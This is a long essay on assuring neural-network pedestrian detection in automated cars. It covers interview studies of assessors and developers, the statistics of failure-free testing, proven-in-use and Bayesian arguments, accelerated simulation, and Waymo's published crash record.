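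Requirements can also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean the backlog that builds up when requirements are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated. When engineers retrain a network or replace a sensor, the documents still describe the old behaviour, and the tests and safety analysis fall behind. They conclude that developers may end up with outdated certification evidence. This is plausible, but the interview quotation they give with that conclusion only explains the purpose of ISO 21448. The paper does not identify any of the 16 participants as an assessor.

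The question of what counts as "safe enough" came up in 16 of Anand's interviews, and an adviser on vehicle approvals said the authorities had no clear understanding of it. An adviser from the driver licensing authority pointed out that the law asks for careful and competent driving without defining it. Participants also disagreed about which human driver an automated car should have to match, since crash rates vary with the driver's age and the age of the car. One regulation adviser, however, worried that authorities were giving up real safety improvements because the systems could not yet meet the highest standard.

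These officials were talking about the behaviour of the car rather than the component performance that the developers discussed. If an authority required an automated car to drive as well as an average person, SMIRK's developers would still have to work out how many pedestrians their network could be allowed to fail to detect.

### Unproven data

Developers in the Swedish workshops agreed that a network could not be robust without carefully selected training data. The data had to match the camera's position and orientation, and even the city or country where the vehicle would drive. Both a car maker and a truck maker took part, so the developers discussed whether images taken from a car would be useful for a truck, whose camera sits much higher. They wanted a way to measure how closely training data matched the planned operating environment.

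Heyn (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, found similar problems in interviews with ten people, including developers, a data scientist and a functional safety manager. The interviewees lacked guidelines for selecting data, did not always know the conditions in which the system was meant to work, and considered the safety standards unsuitable.

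Labels can be wrong as well. In the group interviews, one developer suspected that annotators missed more people in images of rainy nights. Another described confusion about which lane a car is in during a lane change. Artificial images might fill some of the gaps in the data, but one participant thought that proving them good enough for validation would take more real data than they saved.

The interviews do not establish that assessors share these worries. The functional safety manager is the closest to an assessor among Heyn's participants, but people in that job organise a project's safety work rather than judge it. Thirteen of Anand's participants talked about data, but they meant the monitoring of cars already on the road. The Dutch interviews also identified a lack of real-world testing as a serious barrier, but this concerns the amount of evidence and does not show that officials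 distrust the training images.

### Training and precedent

Officials give the clearest support to doubts about their own organisations. One adviser told Anand that the inspectors who approve cars were "not willing to learn new tricks". Anand found six passages about resistance to change, but they came from three advisers describing inspectors. The test inspector in the study complained instead that developers and inspectors now had to negotiate much more to agree on whether a system complied. A senior manager said that inspectors were turning into auditors and needed far more technical knowledge. Advisers may therefore see stubbornness when inspectors are reluctant because their job has become harder.

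A Dutch adviser described approval authorities in Europe as competitive and uncooperative. If so, an inspector in one country may have no access to a useful precedent in another. In the 2017 survey, a respondent from the process industry also mentioned a knowledge gap between industry and regulators, so complaints about that gap are not new or limited to cars.

*Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning* (Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman, *Journal of Safety Research*, 2023) reports similar concerns. The researchers held in-depth interviews with leading experts from regulators and industry about systems that keep learning after they enter service. Such systems are harder to assess than SMIRK, whose weights stay frozen. The researchers identified ten themes. They found, among other difficulties, that regulators would struggle to build and keep enough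 knowledge and staff, and that it would be hard to define in advance the boundaries within which a system could change without a new approval.

Even so, the experts strongly supported allowing changes within such boundaries. They also strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case and operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use. They disagreed about whether a person should have to oversee each change. They thought reform was possible within the current regulatory frameworks. The experts were therefore open to machine learning, though they doubted that regulators were ready for it. However, Ballingall and colleagues combined the views of regulators and industry in these findings, so support may have been stronger in one group than in the other.

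### How assessors read safety cases in general

*The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023), a paper for the European safety conference ESREL, includes more assessors from outside the approval authorities. It draws on interviews with 35 experts from 17 companies and organisations, mostly in Norway and Sweden. More than 15 of the experts were assessors, and about half of the 35 had held more than one role. The paper does not cover neural networks or other AI because none of the companies developed AI systems.

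Ten of the 17 companies explained why they wrote safety cases, and all ten said it was to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. Six said that this was also how a safety case builds confidence that a product is safe. One company thought that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how people worked. Three had started to attach a probability to each claim and argument to show how strongly they believed it. The study counts answers by company, so readers cannot tell which of these views came from assessors.

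If assessors do rely on compliance in this way, a neural network is a problem for them even when its test results are good, because Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires evidence that the developers cannot supply. Retraining would cause further difficulty, because only eight of the 17 companies recorded how the parts of the product related to the safety case. Without such a record, developers can easily change a component and overlook the argument that depended on it.

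### No count of rejections

None of these studies measures how often assessors reject evidence about neural networks. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many networks developers had submitted, what verdict each one received and why. Public disputes cannot provide this information. National regulators' objections to Tesla's driving system, for example, concern only one product, and many assessments take place in private.

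Even a complete set of final reports would not show every design that assessors had in effect refused. A developer who hears at an interim assessment that an argument will fail can restrict the function, add a radar or abandon the network. The final report would then record acceptance of the changed design.

The interviews are also limited because most of the developers came from the Swedish car industry, and nearly all of the interviews took place before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. That document could ease the doubts about requirements, data and precedent because it gives developers and assessors common expectations. Saeeda and Abraham spoke to developers and researchers a few months after its publication, so their interviews cannot show whether it has changed how assessors judge a neural network.

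## How much testing a statistical claim needs

A developer needs a suitable sample of encounters and some arithmetic to turn a count of missed pedestrians into a claim about future driving. The arithmetic also determines how large the sample must be. For the failure rates in safety standards, the required sample is often too large to collect before the car goes on sale.

### Testing without a single miss

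Suppose that a detector misses each pedestrian with the same unknown probability *p*, and that a miss in one encounter makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability that it detects all of *n* pedestrians is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester chooses a confidence level *C*, commonly 95%, and rules out any *p* for which a clean run would have had a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

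(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

It takes only 42 encounters without a miss to demonstrate that SMIRK meets its requirement to miss at most 7% of pedestrians. A limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and each time the limit is made ten times stricter, the test needs ten times as many.

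If the test plan allows one miss, the probability of seeing no more than one has to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With λ = *np*, this is very nearly e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) ≤ 0.05, which holds once λ reaches 4.74. For the limit of one in 10,000, the test therefore grows to about 47,000 encounters, or about 63,000 if the plan allows two misses.

The team has to choose its plan before it starts. Suppose it plans for 30,000 clean encounters, sees one miss, and then continues to 47,000 in the hope of passing the longer test. A detector exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, with a total probability of about 7.6%, so the team can no longer claim 95% confidence.

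Good detectors can also fail. The table gives the probability of passing each test for detectors with different true miss rates.

| True miss rate | No miss in 30,000 | At most one miss in 47,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% |

A detector twice as good as required will probably fail the shorter test. A developer who expects to pass needs either more testing or a detector about ten times better than required.

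A pass applies only to the average over all encounters. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, a representative sample of 30,000 contains about 300 foggy ones. With no misses among those 300, the tester can rule out a miss rate in fog above 1%, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall claim. Claiming a miss rate of one in 10,000 in fog would need 30,000 encounters in fog.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

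A camera that records 30 frames per second takes 120 frames of a pedestrian in four seconds, so 250 such encounters produce 30,000 frames. A developer who presented these as the 30,000 trials above would overstate the evidence, because the frames from each encounter show the same person in the same coat against the same wall. If the detector misses this person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. In the extreme case, all 120 frames succeed or fail together, so the test contains only 250 trials and can exclude only miss rates above 3/250, or 1.2%.

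Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows or blocks the car's planned movement. They count each decision by the monitor as one trial, however many camera or lidar samples went into it. Successive decisions can still depend on one another, and Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best". Whole encounters also depend on one another, though less strongly, if a team collects them on one street during one evening.

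Each trial also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. If the monitor allows a movement and nobody intervenes, the next few seconds of the recording usually show whether that was right. If it brakes, the recording cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad propose that analysts use data recorded before the braking to simulate what would have happened without it, which adds the simulation's uncertainty to the count. This uncertainty particularly affects counts of ghost braking, in which the monitor brakes unnecessarily.

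### From one detector to a whole car

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the required distance without a death, 3/*p*, is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

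That is the shortest test at 95% confidence, and a car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing it. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If a car's true rate *r* is 20% below the human rate, the difference *d* is 2.18 × 10⁻⁹ per mile. A rate estimated over *n* miles has a standard error of √(*r*/*n*), and for one-sided 95% confidence *d* should be at least 1.645 standard errors:

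*n* = 1.645² · *r* / *d*² ≈ 5 billion miles

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give RAND's figure for this case as 4.97 billion miles and calculate that about 43 people would die during the testing. Even then, the car would have only about an even chance of showing it was better, because its measured fatality rate is as likely to fall above the true rate as below it.

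Wachenfeld and Winner, two engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, calculated a test distance of 6.62 billion kilometres for an automated motorway system in Germany. They started from one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres on German motorways and multiplied the distance by ten. A system as safe as human drivers would then have about ten fatal accidents during the test, and one twice as safe would have about five. The less safe system has only a nearly 7% chance of five or fewer, so the safer one has roughly an even chance of a result that separates the two at about 95% confidence. The distance is much greater than RAND's 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres), partly because motorways are safer per kilometre and partly because the German calculation allows for fatal accidents during the test.

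Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive far enough. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance sooner, but by then the public is exposed to the risk.

Claims about crashes of all kinds need much less testing than claims about deaths. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash probability for an average American driver at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. At that rate, the zero-failure bound gives 1.6 million crash-free miles. Such a test mostly concerns minor collisions, so a developer would need a further argument to connect it to deaths.

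### The limits that researchers described in 1993

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before they faced it with self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of the system's reliability.

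Even if a team fixes each fault it finds and extrapolates the improvement, testing can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six stages of bug removal. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and they extended it to the required rate, although nothing guarantees that it continues that far. By that estimate, the team would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take an average of 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

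Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same mission reliability takes more than a million years for a system with ten inputs per second, about 32 years for one with an input every hour, and 16 days for one with an input every month. For SMIRK, the benefit would depend on the type of failure. It can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, perhaps a few times per hour on a rural road, so a test for missed pedestrians could skip the empty stretches. But it could brake for a shadow at any moment, so a test for ghost braking has to include them.

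Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by another route. They asked what an observer can predict after *t* hours without a failure. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of another *s* hours without a failure is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the result is one half, so a thousand hours of testing without a failure justifies a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Testing alone therefore cannot support strong confidence about a period of operation much longer than the test. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, a million hours of failure-free testing would give only a 0.25% chance that the whole fleet completes its first year without a failure.

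Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work was directly prompted by a requirement for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour in some safety-critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, SIL 4, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

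### "Proven in use" in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers supporting processes, lets a developer argue statistically that an existing component is "proven in use" and rely on its service record in place of some of the usual development evidence. The manufacturer counts observable incidents, which are failures reported from the field that could have violated a safety goal. It must show with 70% confidence that their rate is below the limit Part 8 sets for the ASIL.

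With no incidents in *t* hours, the probability of a clean record at rate λ is e^(−λ*t*), which has to be at most 0.3. Since −ln(0.3) is about 1.2,

*t* ≥ 1.2/λ

For ASIL D, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the required service period is 1.2 billion hours. The last column of the table shows the period required at the more common 95% confidence level.

| ASIL | Limit on observable incidents | Clean hours at 70% confidence | Clean hours at 95% confidence |
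| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 12 million | 30 million |
| B | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 120 million | 300 million |
| C | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 120 million | 300 million |
| D | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |

One incident would raise the required hours from 1.2 billion to about 2.4 billion. A million cars driven 400 hours a year each would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years. This route is therefore realistic for a mass-produced part, but it cannot justify putting the first million cars on the road.

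A developer would have particular trouble showing that a neural network's record belongs to the component being reused. The worked example in Part 10, the standard's guidance (ISO, 2012), includes an analysis of changes before the target values. After retraining a network, the developer would have to show why hours driven with the old weights still count.

A service record also includes only the incidents that the manufacturer hears about. In a car with SMIRK's function, the driver usually brakes when the network misses a pedestrian, and may not notice that the system should have reacted. If the manufacturer learns of one incident in ten, 1.2 billion hours without a report support a limit of only 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times weaker than ASIL D requires. Ghost braking is easier to notice, so a service record is more informative about that hazard.

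### How much driving can prior evidence save?

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results. But almost nobody can justify a complete distribution for a new car, and when failures are absent or rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

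Zhao, Strigini and other researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. If the claim is that the rate is at most *p* (with *p* above ε), the worst prior for a clean run puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. After *n* clean miles, the confidence is then

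θ · (1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ · (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ) · (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Each clean mile reduces the weight of the bad case slightly more than that of the good one. Setting the expression equal to *C* and solving for *n* gives, for small rates,

*n* ≈ ln[*C* · (1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*) · θ)] / (*p* − ε)

In their example, Zhao and colleagues set the claim at the human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and the goal at one hundredth of that rate. They calculated the distance for prior confidences of 10% and 90%. The other two rows below come from the formula.

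| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The assessor thus needs about 50% prior confidence just to match RAND's 275 million miles. With 90%, the distance falls by three quarters. With 95%, no driving is necessary, because the assessor was already confident enough before the test began. (The method never supports a claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives.)

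A prior confidence of 90% that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong starting position. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because developers can verify these by conventional methods. An assessor could also ask how often earlier systems with comparable verification proved free of dangerous faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount, provided that the tests use the same version of the software. These sources of confidence all provide evidence about design, which a pedestrian-detection network mostly lacks, so a developer who relies on the network alone would struggle to justify even 50% confidence.

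The conservative method requires many more miles when deaths occur during the test. For a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, with 43 deaths observed, Zhao and colleagues calculated a requirement of 78.9 billion miles at 90% prior confidence, compared with RAND's 4.97 billion. They argue that the stricter requirement serves public safety because other priors can contain unintended optimistic assumptions.

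The amount of testing needed also depends on whether the records distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that, like SMIRK, can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. To restore the assessor's confidence, it then needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions if the analysis distinguishes the two types of failure, but only about a thousandth as many if it does not. An assessor who ignores the types, perhaps because the log omits them, could therefore accept the monitor far too early.

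With a weaker prior, a single missed danger can destroy confidence in a way that no further testing can repair. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. The prior may then include a good monitor that gives false alarms but never misses a danger. One miss rules out that monitor, so all the probability moves to the bad one. The remedy is evidence that neither type of failure can be rarer than some small rate, such as a finding that comparable detectors all make both kinds of error.

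Doubt about whether trials are independent can also reduce the confidence that a long run without failures provides. Salako and Muhammad calculated the worst-case confidence for an assessor with such doubt, and found that it rose with the first failure-free results, then fell, and eventually approached zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the monitor is reliable, but it may also mean that the car has met only easy conditions. The smaller the assessor's initial doubt, the longer the results agree with the ordinary calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found the same decline in confidence for claims about fatalities per mile. It also found that a few failures could let confidence recover with further testing, presumably because they show that the test has reached difficult conditions.

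### Making crashes more frequent in simulation

In a simulator, engineers do not have to wait for dangerous situations. They can make other cars brake hard or cut in far more often than real drivers do, and then correct for the difference. This method is importance sampling, which *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes as tilting the probabilities towards dangerous events. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a traffic situation *x* on real roads and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, each crash counts with the weight

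*W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of 10,000 ordinary runs, and the car under test crashes in one of 100 such situations. The crash rate is then one in a million runs. If the engineers make the other car cut in during half the runs, they see a crash about once in 200 runs. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they multiply this rate by a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000. The result, 1/200 × 1/5,000, is again one in a million, but estimating it this way takes far fewer runs.

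Real traffic involves so many vehicles and possible manoeuvres that good test probabilities are hard to choose by hand. Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) trained a neural network to choose them. It controls the surrounding vehicles, which mostly drive normally but sometimes move aggressively when that might cause a crash. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a reward for useful ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. In one experiment, training succeeded after they discarded the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical to safety.

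Their basic test had the car drive 400 metres on a simulated two-lane motorway. It crashed in about 1.6 out of ten million ordinary runs. Estimating such a small probability *μ* to within 30% at 90% confidence takes

*n* ≈ 1.645² / (0.3² · *μ*) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸ runs

which matches the number that Feng and colleagues report for ordinary simulation and corresponds to about 30 crashes. Their trained traffic raised the crash rate to about three in a thousand, and an average of 91,000 runs gave the same precision. The saving is a factor of about 2,100, or 36,000 simulated kilometres in place of 76 million. These 91,000 runs contain nearly 300 crashes, ten times as many as the ordinary test needs, because crashes with very unequal weights provide less information than the same number of equally weighted ones.

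A simulated roundabout gave a similar speed-up of about 2,400 times, and Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same learning method to create adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures. That use is less demanding because a developer who only wants to find and fix a failure does not need its exact probability.

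Finding more failures does not necessarily make a car much safer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A team that searches for unusual scenarios may fix many such faults and leave one that causes failures more often. Even if the team covers every scenario on a list, it cannot estimate a failure rate unless it knows how often each scenario occurs on the road.

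Accelerated tests can produce estimates that look precise but are too low. This can happen when the artificial traffic rarely produces a danger that is common on real roads. The few crashes that danger causes carry enormous weights, and a test may finish before any of them appears. Feng and colleagues saw an underestimate when they trained the traffic by a more standard procedure, in which the network learned from situations it had selected itself.

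They call their final method unbiased, meaning that its results agree on average with those of the ordinary simulation. The accelerated test therefore inherits any errors in that simulation, which they built from recordings of real driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated number of crashes from cutting in will be about half the true number. More runs reduce sampling error, but they do not correct this error or account for hazards that the simulator cannot produce.

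For a pedestrian detector, this limitation is serious. SUMO, the traffic simulator behind the test-track experiments, models vehicle movement and does not produce camera images. Its results therefore show how a car responds to traffic, but give little evidence of whether a network will recognise a person in fog. A developer who wanted the same speed-up for SMIRK would need artificial images that cause the network to fail as often as real ones do. Checking this directly for very rare misses would take nearly as many real encounters as the simulation was supposed to save, though comparing more common errors could at least reveal a poor simulator. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found no rigorous method for measuring a simulator's fidelity and converting the result into a margin on the estimated risk. They propose a measure of how well risk estimates from synthetic and real tests agree,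 but describe it as only a first step.

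## Whether statistics can replace evidence about design

Developers who cannot supply the usual design evidence for a neural network may ask an assessor to accept test results instead. They could be claiming that statistics are sufficient to release a new car, that statistics become sufficient once a fleet has driven far enough, or only that an assessor needs statistics as well as other evidence. An argument that refutes the first claim may not refute the other two.

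### The argument for substitution

Testing measures the car's behaviour, which is what hurts or spares people. Reviews of a neural network support only weak conclusions about its behaviour, but counting its failures works as well as it does for any other component.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues come closest to arguing that statistics can replace evidence about design in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024). They surveyed research, standards and regulation and concluded that any approach to assuring AI has to depend on data. A network's behaviour comes from its training data and from what it encounters in use, and they do not expect formal proofs for systems this complex. They also see a practical advantage, since assessors could apply the same data-based methods to each new type of network without studying how it works.

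The design evidence for ordinary software also has weaknesses. Safety standards assume that more rigorous methods mean less risk. *Software Safety*, by the safety researcher John McDermid, asks how much evidence supports this and questions some of the assumptions behind the standards. IEC 61508 ranks its techniques by the engineering judgement of experts, who had little or no data on how well each one worked. The railway software standard EN 50128 prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the permitted failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

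Careful development has also produced some very unreliable software. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy the rocket.

The lack of process evidence therefore weakens the case for a network less than the standards suggest. But this criticism does not by itself justify relying on crash counts. McDermid, like *Software Safety Arguments*, favours "product-based" evidence, meaning evidence about the finished software, which can include analysis as well as tests.

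Human drivers get their licences by passing a test of behaviour. The examiner does not inspect anyone's brain, and the drive is far too short to establish a crash rate. A short test can be enough because the examiner already knows a lot about people, for example that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a newly trained network, so the same reasoning does not justify a short test of a network.

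### Waymo's crash counts

Real crash counts avoid this difficulty if the fleet is large enough. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, publishes its record on its *Safety Impact* page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator. It compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. The figures for human drivers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and the injury rate includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police.

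| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as known. Waymo plots its own intervals on charts. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes.

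Chance cannot explain differences this large, and the injury result does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the expected human figure falls to about 700 and the reduction falls to 74%. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, and Waymo classes a case as unknown if it cannot obtain the police report. Even if three more crashes belonged in the serious-injury row, the reduction would still be about 90%.

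*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in general, a group that includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

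Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference that could be chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators that report to the regulator, and its results for intersections are consistent with Waymo's. Its method works for companies that do not publish mileage, but it cannot show whether their cars crash more or less often than people do.

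The record cannot yet settle the question of deaths. The row for serious injuries includes them, but Waymo gives no separate comparison because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over this distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo is no worse than that average, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. (City streets have their own fatality rate, so the national figure is only a guide.)

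Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before releasing it, and then uses its crash record to check that the process works. It does not offer the record as a replacement for other evidence. The record also covers a complete service with its own sensors, maps and remote staff, so an assessor cannot use it to judge the pedestrian detector alone, and another company cannot use it for a different car.

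### Averages and rare situations

Average risk can be low even when the roads have become more dangerous for some group of people. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, discuss "positive risk balance", the common criterion that a self-driving car should be safer than a human driver. They argue that a credible target should account for how the risk is distributed, for example whether pedestrians face more of it, and should use figures for human drivers in comparable conditions.

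Waymo's breakdown largely resolves this concern for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It has no figures for wheelchair users or children, and seven pedestrian crashes are too few to split into smaller groups.

Rare situations cause a different problem. Suppose a detector always misses the pedestrian in 10,000 unusual scenes, such as someone carrying a mattress, and each scene occurs once in 100 million encounters. Together, these scenes cause one miss in 10,000 encounters. A test of 30,000 encounters will reveal about three of them. If the developers retrain the network and it handles those three, 9,997 remain and the miss rate has hardly changed.

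This is a strong objection to finding failures, fixing them and assuming that few are left. It is a weaker objection to statistics, because a representative sample measures the total miss rate without anyone having to list the scenes. But a sample can stop being representative when the roads or the software change.

### When the roads change

Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore provides little evidence of how the same cars would perform on a mountain road in winter.

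Engineers can prepare for some changes by making the test harder than the road. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, set out the reasoning. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability of failure in situation type *i*, *r*ᵢ the frequency of that type on the road, and *s*ᵢ its frequency in the test. If the test contains more of the situations in which failure is likely, then

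Σ *r*ᵢ · *q*ᵢ ≤ Σ *s*ᵢ · *q*ᵢ

and the failure rate on the road is no higher than in the test. For example, suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in fog and one in 10,000 otherwise. If fog makes up 10% of the test but 1% of real driving, the miss rate is about 0.11% in the test and 0.02% on the road. An upper limit established in the test then holds on the road too, and nobody needs to know exactly how often it is foggy.

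The method fails if the engineers are wrong about which situations are hard, or if their test fog is easier to see through than real fog. Salako and colleagues therefore assign a probability to the claim that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record adds to confidence under such a claim. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that a vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in the new conditions and 14% in the old. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, confidence in the one-in-1,000 claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 successes from the old conditions raises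 it to 89.9%, but by then it is levelling off towards a limit set by the assessor's starting assumptions, which more driving in the old conditions cannot raise.

### When the software changes

An update can make an earlier sample weaker evidence, even if the roads stay the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that models with a constant failure rate suit a vehicle and conditions that do not change. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a neural network changes its weights and makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete.

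Waymo's totals combine all of its releases, but recent driving makes up a large share of them. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles up to the end of 2025, so it drove more than 90 million in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had roughly 340 injury crashes over 90 million miles, which is plenty for a comparison. A release that stays on the road for one month covers perhaps 15 million miles. Human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance, but only about three would involve serious injuries. Waymo could therefore compare a one-month release with human drivers on injury crashes overall, but would learn little about serious ones.

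One response is to carry some confidence over from the old version. IEC 61508 accepts a "proven in use" record only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. Their method uses the old record together with a stated confidence that the new version is no worse. If developers have only removed known defects, that confidence depends on how often similar repairs have made things worse. If they have added an independent safety monitor, it can usually be very high, because the car then misses a danger only when the original system and the monitor both miss it. (The monitor can still add ghost braking.)

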